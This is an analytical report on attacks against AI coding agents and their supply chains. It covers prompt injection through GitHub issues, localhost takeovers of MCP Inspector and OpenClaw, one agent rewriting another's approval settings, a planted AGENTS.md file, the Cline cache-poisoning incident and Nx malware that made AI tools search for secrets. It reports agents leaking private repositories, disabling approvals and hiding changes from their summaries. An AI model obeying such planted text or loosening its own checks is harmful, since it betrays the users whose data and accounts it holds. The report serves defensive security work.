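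A disclosure in July 2026 concerned Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code and managing software projects. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that when a coding agent helped a developer with a review, hidden instructions could lead it to use the developer's permissions to reach data in another project. Microsoft used spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from its user's instructions, but applied it unevenly. The company acknowledged and triaged the report. Unlike the Supabase attack, this one crossed from one project to another, so a token limited to the project under review would have blocked it even if the model had followed the instructions.

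### Whether better-trained models would be enough

Invariant Labs argues that training a model to behave well cannot replace controls on the system around it. Its evidence is that Claude 4 Opus, a recent model at the time, followed a fairly simple injection despite extensive safety training. It adds that many ready-made injection detectors missed the attack.

One successful run does not establish how often the attack worked. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tools, newer Claude models resisted far more often than older ones. Most of those attacks arrived by a different channel, so the results do not apply directly to GitHub issues, but they make it doubtful that the May 2025 issue would work as easily against the best current models.

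The reduction matters most when attacks are rare and a person is watching. Agents that start automatically give an attacker more opportunities. In July 2026, the security company Noma reported an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an agent backed by Claude or GitHub Copilot when something happens in a repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned to someone. The workflow could post comments and read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

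Levi wrote an issue that appeared to come from a sales executive. The agent fetched introductory files from a public and a private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. No person had to approve the agent's actions, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

GitHub had guardrails against this, but Levi got past them by trying variations until a small change in wording worked. An average success rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep retrying in this way. Anyone can open issues in a public repository, and if an automatic workflow replies in public, the attacker can see which attempts fail. Some products claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate that Willison considers a failing grade in web security.

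The workflow's permissions mattered as much as the model's mistake. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to an "over-permissioned workflow" and a failed guardrail. GitHub's guidance already recommended least privilege and sending the agent's changes through a separate step with its own permissions. That step can restrict an agent to posting comments, but it doesn't ensure that the comments contain only public information. Removing the workflow's access to private repositories would have prevented the leak, no matter how Levi worded the issue.

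Noma proposed that GitHub warn developers in its documentation about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the warning when the attack became public and did not answer a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site.

Invariant Labs also argues that which actions are safe varies from one organisation to another, and that training cannot cover every organisation's rules. Suppose the secretary asks an agent to put a list of recent walks on the club's public website, and the notes on those walks, some of which may mention a member's illness, are in the private repository. Even with no attacker involved, a model that never followed a planted instruction could still publish something the club wanted to keep private. The model would need to be given the club's rules, or the system would have to prevent it from moving those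 notes.

This conclusion suits Invariant Labs' business. Supabase had more reason to hope that warning the model would be enough, since its customers could then have used live databases as they wished, but it reached the same conclusion after trying such warnings. Developers are nevertheless giving models more responsibility. On several paid plans, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, in which it does not ask the user about every action. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, takes this as a sign that Anthropic is confident in the mode. That confidence may be reasonable for an agent that can read only public code, but an agent that also holds a token for private repositories can leak their contents after a single mistake.

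## Local services and shared settings on a developer's computer

Most of the attacks described so far depended on text that a model read and followed. On a developer's computer, an attacker can sometimes reach an agent's tools without influencing the model, by contacting a program that runs alongside the agent. An attacker can also change a settings or instruction file that the agent reads when it starts. Both methods exploit the assumption that the user wanted everything already on the computer to be there.

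### Why developers trust localhost

Programs on one computer often exchange messages over network connections to localhost. Other computers, such as a stranger's laptop on the same café wifi, can't connect to a service that listens only on localhost. Many developers conclude that every request comes from the user, so they leave out the password they would require on a public website.

But other programs on the computer can connect too, including the browser, which runs code written by whoever owns the page. Suppose the secretary's file store is a service on localhost that accepts every request. When the secretary opens the museum's site, the page's code runs on the secretary's laptop. If that code contacts the file store, the connection comes from the laptop, just as the assistant's would.

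Websites have contacted local services on their visitors' computers for years. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) mentions that eBay scanned its visitors' computers for listening programs, and that Meta and Yandex used localhost to track people.

Browsers partly protect local services from malicious web pages. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, explains that under the same-origin policy, code from one site cannot read data from another unless the other site permits it. But a request can do harm even if the page never sees the reply, as with a forged bank transfer. The policy also doesn't cover WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The browser sends the server the address of the site that opened a WebSocket, but the server has to decide whether to refuse the connection, and according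 to Luz most servers never check.

Browser makers have started to restrict access to localhost. In February 2026 the protection was still uneven:

| Browser | Ordinary requests from a website to localhost | WebSocket connections to localhost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Edge | The browser asks the user first | Allowed without asking |
| Firefox | The browser asks only if the user has chosen strict tracking protection | The same |
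| Safari | No permission prompt | Blocked if the page uses HTTPS and the connection is unencrypted |

A local service has to check requests itself. The simplest method is an origin check, in which the service refuses a request unless it recognises the site named as the request's source. Code in a web page cannot change that name because the browser fills it in. Other programs can put any name there, so an origin check doesn't protect against a malicious program on the same computer.

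Authentication can protect against both by requiring the caller to present a secret, such as a random token that the service generates when it starts. This works as long as the attacker can't read or guess the secret.

An attacker can also try to get around the same-origin policy with DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into the numerical address of a computer, and whoever owns the name chooses the address. The attacker serves the browser a page, then changes the DNS record so that the same name leads to the visitor's own computer. The browser identifies a site by its name, which hasn't changed, so it treats the local service as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read the service's replies.

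The service can detect this because the browser's request still lists the attacker's domain as the host. A service that accepts only requests for localhost will refuse it. Authentication also works, since the page doesn't have the secret.

### MCP Inspector

MCP Inspector is Anthropic's official tool for testing MCP servers. It has a web interface and a proxy that passes messages between the interface and the server being tested. Many MCP servers are programs on the developer's computer, so the proxy also had to be able to start programs.

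Before version 0.14.1, the proxy required no authentication, so anything that could connect to it could make it run a command. Its documentation told developers to use it only on trusted networks, such as localhost.

Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo Security, showed that a public web page could connect to the proxy. If a developer opened the page while the Inspector was running, code in the page sent the proxy a request that made it run a command of the attacker's choice. The demonstration relied on a 19-year-old flaw in how browsers handled a special address that leads to localhost. Lumelsky showed that DNS rebinding also worked.

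This was cross-site request forgery, with the proxy as the confused deputy. The forged bank transfer worked only if the victim was logged in to the bank, but this attack didn't depend on a login because the Inspector had none.

The attacker could then do anything the developer's account could do, including reading private files, using any keys stored in them for services such as GitHub, and trying to reach other computers on the network. The attack didn't involve a model, so there was no tool call for the user to refuse.

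The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and the US standards agency NIST classifies it as missing authentication. The security company Tenable reported more than 38,000 downloads of the Inspector a week and wrote that a victim only had to visit a malicious website. The Inspector also had to be running, so the number of downloads overstates how many people were at risk at any one time. But a command in the official quickstart guide started the proxy in the background, and some developers may not have known it was running. Lumelsky also found copies that anyone on the internet could contact directly, without a developer opening a page.

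Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1, and GitLab's copy of the advisory is dated 13 June 2025. The proxy now requires a random session token by default and checks the origin and host name. Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April, but Anthropic told it that another researcher had already done so on 26 March. The advisory credits Rémy Marot of Tenable.

The session token does the same job as the random value in a bank's form, and it works here because the attacker's page cannot read it.

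A later flaw bypassed this protection. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package*, an untrusted MCP server could send the Inspector a web address that caused the attacker's code to run in the Inspector's own page. The code could then use the proxy to run commands. An origin check does little to stop this, because the request comes from that page. Version 0.16.6 fixed the handling of such addresses.

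### The OpenClaw gateway

The local service in OpenClaw had authentication, but it made exceptions for localhost. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that its creator, Peter Steinberger, released in January 2026. It runs on the user's computer and connects to messaging apps, calendars, files and development tools. Within about a month it had more than 200,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks.

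The central component is a gateway that listens for WebSocket connections on localhost. It manages conversations with the model and stores the settings, including keys for other services. It also controls "nodes", which are companion programs on the user's phone or other computers. A node may be able to run commands, take pictures or read contacts.

Oasis Security, where Luz leads research, found three missing checks. DeepSeaX, in *ClawJacked*, uses the name by which the attack became known.

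The first gap was that the gateway applied the origin check only to callers that identified themselves as OpenClaw's web dashboard or chat page. Command-line tools and phone apps don't run in a browser, so the developers saw no need to check where their connections came from. But the gateway relied on callers to identify themselves, so a web page could avoid the check by claiming to be a command-line tool.

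The second was in how OpenClaw approved new devices. It normally asked the user before accepting one, but it silently accepted connections from the same computer. Luz describes this as a clash between two ways of judging where a connection comes from. On the web, the source is the site whose page opened the connection, while at the network level it is the computer running the browser. The gateway used the network-level source to decide whether to ask for approval.

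The third was the limit on password guesses. OpenClaw allowed ten attempts a minute and locked out anyone who exceeded that for five minutes, but neither rule applied to localhost. Oasis made more than 300 guesses a second from a web page. The difference is large even if an attacker under the normal rules never triggers the lockout:

| Passwords to try | From localhost without a limit | At ten a minute |
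|---|---|---|
| 100 | Less than a second | About 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | About 30 seconds | Almost 17 hours |
| 100,000 | About five minutes | Almost a week |

A user might easily leave a page open for five minutes, but probably not for a week. Luz writes that a password chosen by a person "does not stand a chance" at the faster rate, but this is true only of common passwords. Eight random lowercase letters have about 209 billion combinations, and trying them all at 300 a second would take 22 years. Users could also set up the gateway with a long random token instead of a password, which would be infeasible to guess at any of these speeds.

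After a correct guess, the attacker had an administrator's access to the gateway. This allowed the attacker to:

- read past conversations and give the agent new instructions
- send messages through the user's connected accounts
- change the gateway's settings and schedule tasks to run later
- send commands to the user's other devices, within the limits set on each device, and change some of the rules about what needed approval.

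The gateway hid the stored keys from anyone who read its settings, but the attacker could still use the services they unlocked by asking the agent. Even an agent that resisted every prompt injection would have followed these instructions, because they arrived through the user's normal channel. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* adds that the attack needed no malicious extension, although researchers had recently found more than 1,000 of them in OpenClaw's marketplace.

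OpenClaw's developers rated the flaw high severity and fixed it within 24 hours of the report. DeepSeaX dates the fixed version, 2026.2.25, to 26 February 2026.

The immediate problem was that OpenClaw made exceptions to checks it already had. Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent* traces the problem to the assumption that local traffic is trustworthy, which had also been the Inspector's problem eight months earlier. Oasis sells software that manages what agents can access, and Luz argues that it would have limited the damage. Narrower permissions might well have done so.

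### Agents that change each other's settings

Two agents on one computer can affect each other without a network connection. A coding agent's settings typically determine which actions need the user's approval and which MCP servers it starts. These settings are usually in ordinary files, which an agent with permission to edit files may be able to change.

Rehberger had already found that a prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings file and turn off approvals. In September 2025 he described a version that involved two agents. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, explains that by then "sensible agents" could no longer change their own settings but could still change another agent's. For example, an injection that reached Copilot could alter Claude Code's configuration to loosen its restrictions, and Claude Code could then do the same for Copilot.

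This is another case of ambient authority. Both agents run under the user's account, and the operating system lets any program in that account write to nearly all of the user's files. When Claude Code next reads its settings, it cannot determine whether the user or Copilot changed them. Approvals may therefore be off even though the user never agreed to that and had carefully reviewed every action in Claude Code for months.

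Copilot's developers could add Claude Code's settings to a list of files that Copilot must not change. But they would need to update the list whenever a new agent came out or an existing one moved its settings. Hardy rejected a rule against writing to BILL for a similar reason.

Rehberger considered the attack "very possible today" with the tools and default settings of 2025. His work was research, but criminals also use settings files. Google Cloud reports that its analysts linked a malicious settings file for code editors such as Visual Studio Code to a group they were already tracking. When someone opened the project's folder, the editor read the file, which then led to a download of the attacker's code. More recently, Tenable described an attack through a software package that placed harmful instructions in the configuration of AI coding assistants. The traditional defence of inspecting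 the package can miss this because the instructions end up outside it.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents also read instruction files that tell them how to work on a project, such as which tests to run. These files are commonly named AGENTS.md. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads AGENTS.md before it starts work. According to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), Claude Code has also done so since September 2026 if a project has no instruction file in Claude's own format.

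Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports a malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and its software had stopped a coding agent from installing a package from a known malware campaign. The researchers traced the instruction to install the package to the file, most of which looked like ordinary engineering guidelines.

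Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever suspects a website. Browsers can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the website chooses its name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a test of Forever's harmless sample by the news site BleepingComputer. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking, though they showed a notification. Brave asked first. Operating systems warn users before running a downloaded program, but an instruction file is only text, so it doesn't trigger that warning.

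The file led Codex to add an outside MCP server to its settings under a name that suggested project tools. Starting this server installed the malicious package. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions would start the server too, even in other folders. The file also contained instructions for Codex to open a second session with approvals and isolation turned off, much as one agent "freed" another in Rehberger's attack.

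Forever ran two different tests:

| Agent | File used | Aim of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The one from the customer's computer | Run the attacker's program | More than 90% |
| Claude Code | One that Forever wrote | Send a login token to Forever's server | About half |

Forever concluded that Claude Code was harder to fool. That may be true, but the two figures don't establish it because the files and aims differed. In most of the Codex runs, Forever replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened a calculator. It ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Cornelißen points out that all the figures come from Forever and nobody else has checked them. It is also unclear what the attack would have done to the customer. David notes that the campaign delivers malware for Windows, while the planted file relied on a macOS component.

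In Forever's data, about half of its customers ran a coding agent in the Downloads folder. These customers are companies, so one employee doing it once might be enough for a company to be counted, and the figure doesn't measure how many sessions are at risk. The attack requires someone to start an agent in Downloads, although Forever writes that nobody has to make a mistake for it to work. People start agents there for ordinary reasons, such as tidying the folder.

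OpenAI and Anthropic could do more to guard against this attack, although Forever Security argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. An agent could ask before following an instruction file that a browser had downloaded, as operating systems already do for programs. Codex could also change its own settings in these tests, a year after Willison wrote that sensible agents had stopped allowing it. Blocking such changes would have kept the attacker's server out of later sessions, though Codex could still have read the file.

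OpenAI had considered a related problem earlier in the year. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md file while Codex was working on a project. The file made Codex add a long delay to the developer's program and leave the delay out of its summary of the changes. According to daily.dev's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, OpenAI concluded that such a library was not significantly riskier than any other compromised library.

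That answer is reasonable for NVIDIA's case, because a malicious library can already run its own code on the developer's computer and gains fairly little from Codex apart from a misleading summary. It would be a poor answer to Forever's case, where a website can save a text file on a visitor's computer but cannot normally run a program there, and the agent gives it that ability.

### What each defence would have stopped

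The obvious defences protect against different parts of these attacks.

| Defence | Web page contacts a local service | One agent changes another's settings | Agent follows a planted instruction file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token for local connections | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Separate container or account for each agent | Limits the damage | Stops it, unless they share settings | Limits the damage |
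| Settings that agents cannot write | Little effect | Stops it | Stops the lasting change, but not the first session |

Authentication for local connections takes the least effort of these measures and should be the default. The program can generate the token itself, and the user hardly notices. The OpenClaw case shows that localhost must not be exempt, since the attack comes from there. MCP's rules about which access tokens a server may accept don't protect a tool that requires no token. Lumelsky prefers the Inspector's new default to the approach of projects that only put a warning in their documentation and rely on users to read it.

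A token offers weaker protection against a malicious program on the same computer. If the service stores its token in one of the user's files, any other program running under that user's account can probably read it. Preventing this requires running the programs in separate accounts or containers. A container is an isolated environment where a program can access only the files and services made available to it. Willison responded to Rehberger's attack by saying that he should make a habit of running coding agents in a locked-down container.

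Two agents in separate containers can't edit each other's settings. But if both work on the same project, they need access to the same folder, and one can leave an instruction file there for the other. Containers may also share less visible things, such as build caches. Nor does a container limit what an agent can do through its accounts elsewhere. If OpenClaw's gateway had been in a container that the browser could reach, the attacker could still have sent messages as the user, though files outside the container would have been safer.

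Separate user accounts have a further weakness, because some agents read settings that apply to everyone on the computer. The security company Cymulate found coding agents that looked for these settings in a folder that did not exist by default. Any user could create the folder and put a settings file in it, and the agent would then run that user's commands whenever anyone else, including an administrator, started it. An agent confined to an account with few permissions could do the same to run commands with another user's permissions. An administrator can prevent this by creating the folder first and not letting anyone else write to it.

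The same approach works for settings in general. The operating system can protect a file from every agent at once, whereas a rule inside Copilot protects it only from Copilot. The file has to belong to an administrator or to an account that no agent uses. If it belongs to the user, marking it read-only isn't enough, because on most systems a program running in the user's account can remove the mark.

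Protecting these settings makes agents less convenient. People often ask a coding agent to install a new MCP server or change its own configuration, and they would then have to make the change themselves or approve it with an administrator's password. This seems worth the trouble for the approval settings and the list of MCP servers, which most people rarely change. It is less practical for instruction files, which developers revise as a project develops and often want the agent to update.

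For those, David recommends starting agents only in folders the user controls, never in Downloads, and treating an instruction file as carefully as code the user is about to run. The first is easy to do and would have prevented the attack that Forever found. The second is harder, because the harmful part was near the end of a long and otherwise dull document.

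## The Cline incident: from an issue title to a published package

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent. The attacker probably got in through another AI agent, which Cline's developers had set up to answer bug reports. An attacker who takes over the system that publishes a popular program can reach everyone who installs it, rather than just one developer's files and accounts.

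### Automated builds, caches and publishing tokens

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub and use GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs, called workflows, at set times or when something happens in a repository. One workflow built and published a test version of Cline every night.

A build needs many outside code libraries, and downloading them each time is slow. So GitHub gives every repository a cache, where one run can save files for later runs. Each entry has a key, a name that later runs use to find it.

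The nightly workflow also needed publishing tokens, which let their holder release new versions. It had one for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, through which Cline distributes its command-line program. It had two more for marketplaces for code editor extensions.

On 21 December 2025, the developers added a workflow to triage issues by sorting them and giving a first response. Whenever anyone opened an issue, the workflow started Claude Opus 4.5, which could read and change files, browse the web and run commands.

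### Four trust decisions

In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could use an issue title to reach Cline's publishing tokens. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms the weaknesses he found. At four points, one part of the system trusted something an attacker could supply.

| What the system trusted | Who could supply it | What used it | What lay beyond |
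|---|---|---|---|
| An issue's title | Anyone with a GitHub account | Claude, in the triage workflow | Commands on the build computer |
| Files in the build cache | Any workflow on the main branch, including triage | The nightly release workflow | Three publishing tokens |
| A publishing token | Whoever had a copy | npm and the two marketplaces | Official releases as well as nightly ones |
| A new version of Cline | Whoever could publish it | The computers of people who installed it | Those people's files and accounts |

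The triage workflow inserted the issue title directly into Claude's prompt, among Cline's own instructions. In the GitHub demonstration that exposed private repositories, Claude instead read the planted text in a tool's result. This difference may help explain why Claude followed the title in all of Khan's tests (he does not say how many he ran), even though Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Khan's text also asked Claude to install a tool, which looked routine, and Claude had no chance to inspect the code that the installation would run.

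Cline had applied least privilege to part of this workflow, which could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the code. The only secret the workflow held directly was a key for Anthropic's service. Someone reviewing those permissions would have seen little danger to the releases. The permissions did not list cache access because any workflow on a repository's main branch can read and write the cache, whether or not it needs to, which is an example of ambient authority.

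GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite a cache entry. But it removes old entries when the cache grows too large, so an attacker could force out the genuine ones and reuse their keys. Khan writes that this became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub started removing entries immediately instead of once a day.

The nightly workflow calculated its key from the file that lists Cline's libraries. A matching key therefore showed that somebody had stored an entry for that list, but not that the stored files were genuine. Hardy's compiler relied on names in the same way. This step didn't involve a language model, so the nightly workflow was a confused deputy of the older kind. Any other way of running code in the triage workflow would have worked equally well for the attacker.

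Cline's official releases did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could publish official releases too. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published the nightly and official versions of its extension under one identity. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions of its command-line program.

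### What Khan tested and what the attacker did

Khan ran only the start of the chain, using a copy of Cline's repository and his own key for Claude. He inferred the rest from Cline's workflow files and his earlier use of the same cache technique on other projects.

Michael Bargury later found that somebody had tried the attack on Cline itself (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). Using an archive of GitHub activity, he recovered an issue that an unknown account had opened on 28 January with planted instructions in the title. The account had copied the instructions from Khan's public test repository.

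Khan's public disclosure on 9 February did not cause the attack, because the issue had appeared 12 days earlier. Khan had reported the flaw privately to Cline through GitHub and by email on 1 January, almost four weeks before the issue appeared, and wrote again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. Cline has since called its response time unacceptable. Khan also contributed to the problem through the public test repository, which showed a working method while the flaw was still open.

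| Step | What Khan tested | Evidence from the real attack |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes Claude run code | It worked in every attempt on his copy | An outsider opened such an issue on 28 January, but Bargury cites no log of Claude's response |
| The nightly workflow loads altered files | He did not try this on Cline | Nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggests tampering |
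| The attacker obtains publishing tokens | He did not try this | On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan they had working tokens for npm and one marketplace |
| The attacker publishes a new version | He did not try this | Somebody did so through npm on 17 February |

The failed runs showed a sign that Khan associates with Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. He considered the triage workflow the most obvious way in but could not confirm it.

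It is also uncertain whether one person did all of this. Bargury's report attributes both the planted issue and the later release to the same account with "high confidence". His working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave this open because someone else could have obtained the stolen tokens. The notes seem more reliable, since Bargury produced the report with an AI investigation tool within two days of the release, and the report contradicts itself on whether he recovered a script the account had deleted.

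Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in the hope of a reward. The same account had just tried a different attack on a test repository where the software company New Relic invited such attempts. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs similarly found the Cline incident more like a prank than a serious attack (*Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, 2026). The harmless contents of the release fit both explanations, but nobody has identified the attacker.

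### Why the first revocation failed

Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes of Khan's disclosure. It also stopped its publishing workflows from using the cache and began to replace its credentials. It needed to replace them even after fixing the workflows, because a copied token keeps working until somebody revokes it.

Cline replaced the tokens for the two marketplaces. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The developers checked npm's page of tokens for their organisation and saw no active tokens, but that page did not include the exposed one.

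Khan warned Cline on 10 February by passing on the anonymous sender's claim, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old publishing tokens. It had also audited every release between 21 December and 9 February, including 41 versions on npm, and found none that it had not authorised. The audit showed that nobody had yet published with a stolen token, but a thief could still have one. Trying the old token to see whether npm refused it would have been a better test. Someone used the old token to publish a package six days after Cline's reply.

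The token was also no longer necessary, according to Plate. Cline had set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts releases from a particular GitHub workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived credential. But Cline had not turned off publishing with long-lived tokens, although npm strongly recommends doing so. Cline's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), lists the short-lived credentials as part of the fix, but they protect the package only if npm also refuses long-lived tokens.

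Cline's rule that a maintainer had to approve official releases did not stop the attack either, because it applied only to the release workflow and the attacker published directly to npm.

Khan recommended a separate package and separate credentials for nightly versions, so that a token stolen from the nightly workflow could not publish an official release. He also advised limiting a triage agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls it needs. Both changes are sensible, but keeping the cache out of release workflows is probably the most valuable. It adds a few minutes to release builds and protects the tokens even if an attacker finds another way to run code in a less important workflow.

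### Eight hours of version 2.3.0

The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 11:26 UTC on 17 February. The program was identical to the previous release except for an added installation script that npm ran automatically. The script installed the personal assistant OpenClaw.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. The release had come from a user account instead of Cline's workflow, and it lacked provenance, a signed record linking a package to its source code and build. It still remained available on npm. Cline released a clean version at 19:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 19:30.

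StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. That count is plausible, because Endor Labs reported 418,545 downloads of Cline's package over the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of people affected may be smaller, because automated builds also download packages. Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

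The two security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith warned that OpenClaw would keep running in the background and give an attacker a lasting foothold. Plate found that the script installed OpenClaw without starting its gateway, and rated the impact as low. Plate's assessment is more convincing because it concerns what this script did, while Likhith describes what OpenClaw can do once set up. Anyone who did start the gateway would have been at risk, because websites could take over OpenClaw through a flaw that was not fixed for another nine days.

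Cline also rated the incident as low severity, and Bargury objected that it was "as high as it gets". The rating fits the harm that followed, but it understates how serious the flaw was, because the same token would have let the attacker publish a program that stole its users' keys.

### Nx: malware that called AI tools

An attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, had caused much more damage six months earlier. That attack involved AI tools at the end of the chain instead of the beginning.

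Juri Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that the attackers put commands in the title of a pull request. An ordinary programming mistake, not a language model, made one of Nx's workflows run them. The workflow also had write access to the repository because Nx still had an old GitHub default. The attackers used this access to run their own script in the publishing workflow and steal the npm token. On 26 August 2025 they published malicious versions of several packages, which stayed available for about four hours.

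When someone installed one of these packages, a script collected tokens and other secrets and uploaded them to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran that tool with settings meant to skip the usual permission prompts and instructed it to search the computer for files worth stealing.

The security company Wiz examined more than a thousand of the leaked collections for *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. It puts the number of users whose secrets became public at more than 1,700. About half of the victims had at least one of the three AI tools, but the AI search produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases:

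- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests.
- Almost a quarter of Gemini's searches failed because by default it could not leave the project's folder.
- Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive.

Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 or so files that the AI searches helped to steal. Reports on the whole attack, including Wiz's, counted more than 2,000 valid secrets, so most of the harm came from ordinary code. These figures cover only people whose data reached GitHub. The script may also have run on other computers but failed to upload anything.

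The AI search was not a confused deputy attack by Rajani and colleagues' definition, because the script already ran with the victim's permissions and could have searched the same files itself. Wiz suggests that using AI made the attack more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but less reliable.

Revocation was slow here too. More than a day after GitHub removed the repositories, almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and the share fell to about 5 per cent. Meanwhile, the attackers used stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. Over 40 per cent of the leaked npm tokens still worked when Wiz published its figures.

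Nx replaced its publishing token with trusted publishing. It now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor, and it requires approval before workflows run on changes from outside contributors. As at Cline, the malicious packages lacked provenance, which helped people recognise them but did not stop anyone from installing them.

npm has since changed a default that both attacks relied on. Version 12, released in July 2026, does not run installation scripts unless the user has allowed them, according to Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, guidance from Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant. They also recommend waiting at least 24 hours before installing a new version, which is longer than either set of bad packages was available. Neither measure is complete. An attacker can put harmful code in the program itself,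 and waiting helps only if somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime.

### Evidence of real attacks in 2026

Attackers have also exploited shared build caches without using an AI agent. In May 2026, they took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a poisoned cache, an unsafe workflow for handling pull requests and the theft of a token from a running build. Short-lived credentials offer little protection against an attacker whose code is already running in the workflow that receives them. In November, Worty and Madder's *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (2026) described a route like Cline's, from an agent that labelled issues,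 through a cache, towards the release of OpenAI's Codex.

Vanderlee and Carrera report that between February and May 2026, a group known as TeamPCP compromised open-source packages to steal credentials, which it sold or shared with extortion gangs. While helping victims respond, Google's investigators saw the group try to move laterally from compromised AI software into the rest of a network. Vanderlee and Carrera do not say how often this happened or whether the group manipulated a model. They also cite the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, which counted 1,444 per cent more malicious packages in 2025 than in 2024. That count covers all open-source packages, so it does not measure attacks on agents.

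The broadest count of planted instructions comes from a Google study published in April 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched Common Crawl, a large archive of public web pages, for known patterns of prompt injection, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. Google explains that there were many false matches because articles about prompt injection often include examples. The remaining texts included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation and some malicious instructions.

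The malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Most of the authors seemed to be individuals experimenting or playing pranks, and they did not use the more advanced methods researchers had published.

Google counted planted texts without measuring how many agents obeyed them. It also left out social media, and its archive of public pages would not include private email, where Barracuda found injections aimed at AI assistants. A search for known patterns will miss new wording and can miss attacks that are visible only briefly. For example, the account that targeted Cline closed its issue and replaced the title after about five minutes.

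## Access tokens: the Salesloft Drift breach and the rules MCP adopted

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen access tokens to read the customer records of companies that had installed Drift, a chat product for websites. The tokens worked for whoever presented them, so the attacker did not have to plant instructions or fool a model. Many agents use the same kind of token to access their tools.

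### One request through OAuth

Suppose the secretary connects the assistant to the club's mailbox, which a mail company offers through an MCP server. In OAuth, the secretary is the person entitled to share the mail, and the assistant is the client, the program that requests access. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that oversees MCP, the mail company's server holds the mail and checks tokens but does not issue them. An authorization server, which a different company may run, issues them.

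Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the login in detail. Its main steps are:

1. The assistant contacts the mailbox server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply tells the assistant where to find the authorization server and which permissions, called scopes, it needs.
2. The assistant makes up a random secret. It opens the secretary's browser at the authorization server and sends along a scrambled form of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the mailbox server.
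3. The secretary logs in, reads what the assistant is asking for and clicks "Allow".
4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a short code.
5. The assistant exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token.
6. The assistant attaches the token to every request it sends to the mailbox server.

The code in step 4 travels through the browser, where another program might intercept it. A thief could not use the code alone, because the authorization server also requires the secret, and only the secret's scrambled form has passed through the browser.

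The scopes determine what the token permits. If the secretary allowed only reading, the mailbox server should refuse a request to send mail. The token also expires, and MCP recommends a short lifetime without specifying its length. But the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens without asking the secretary again, so one approval can give access for months.

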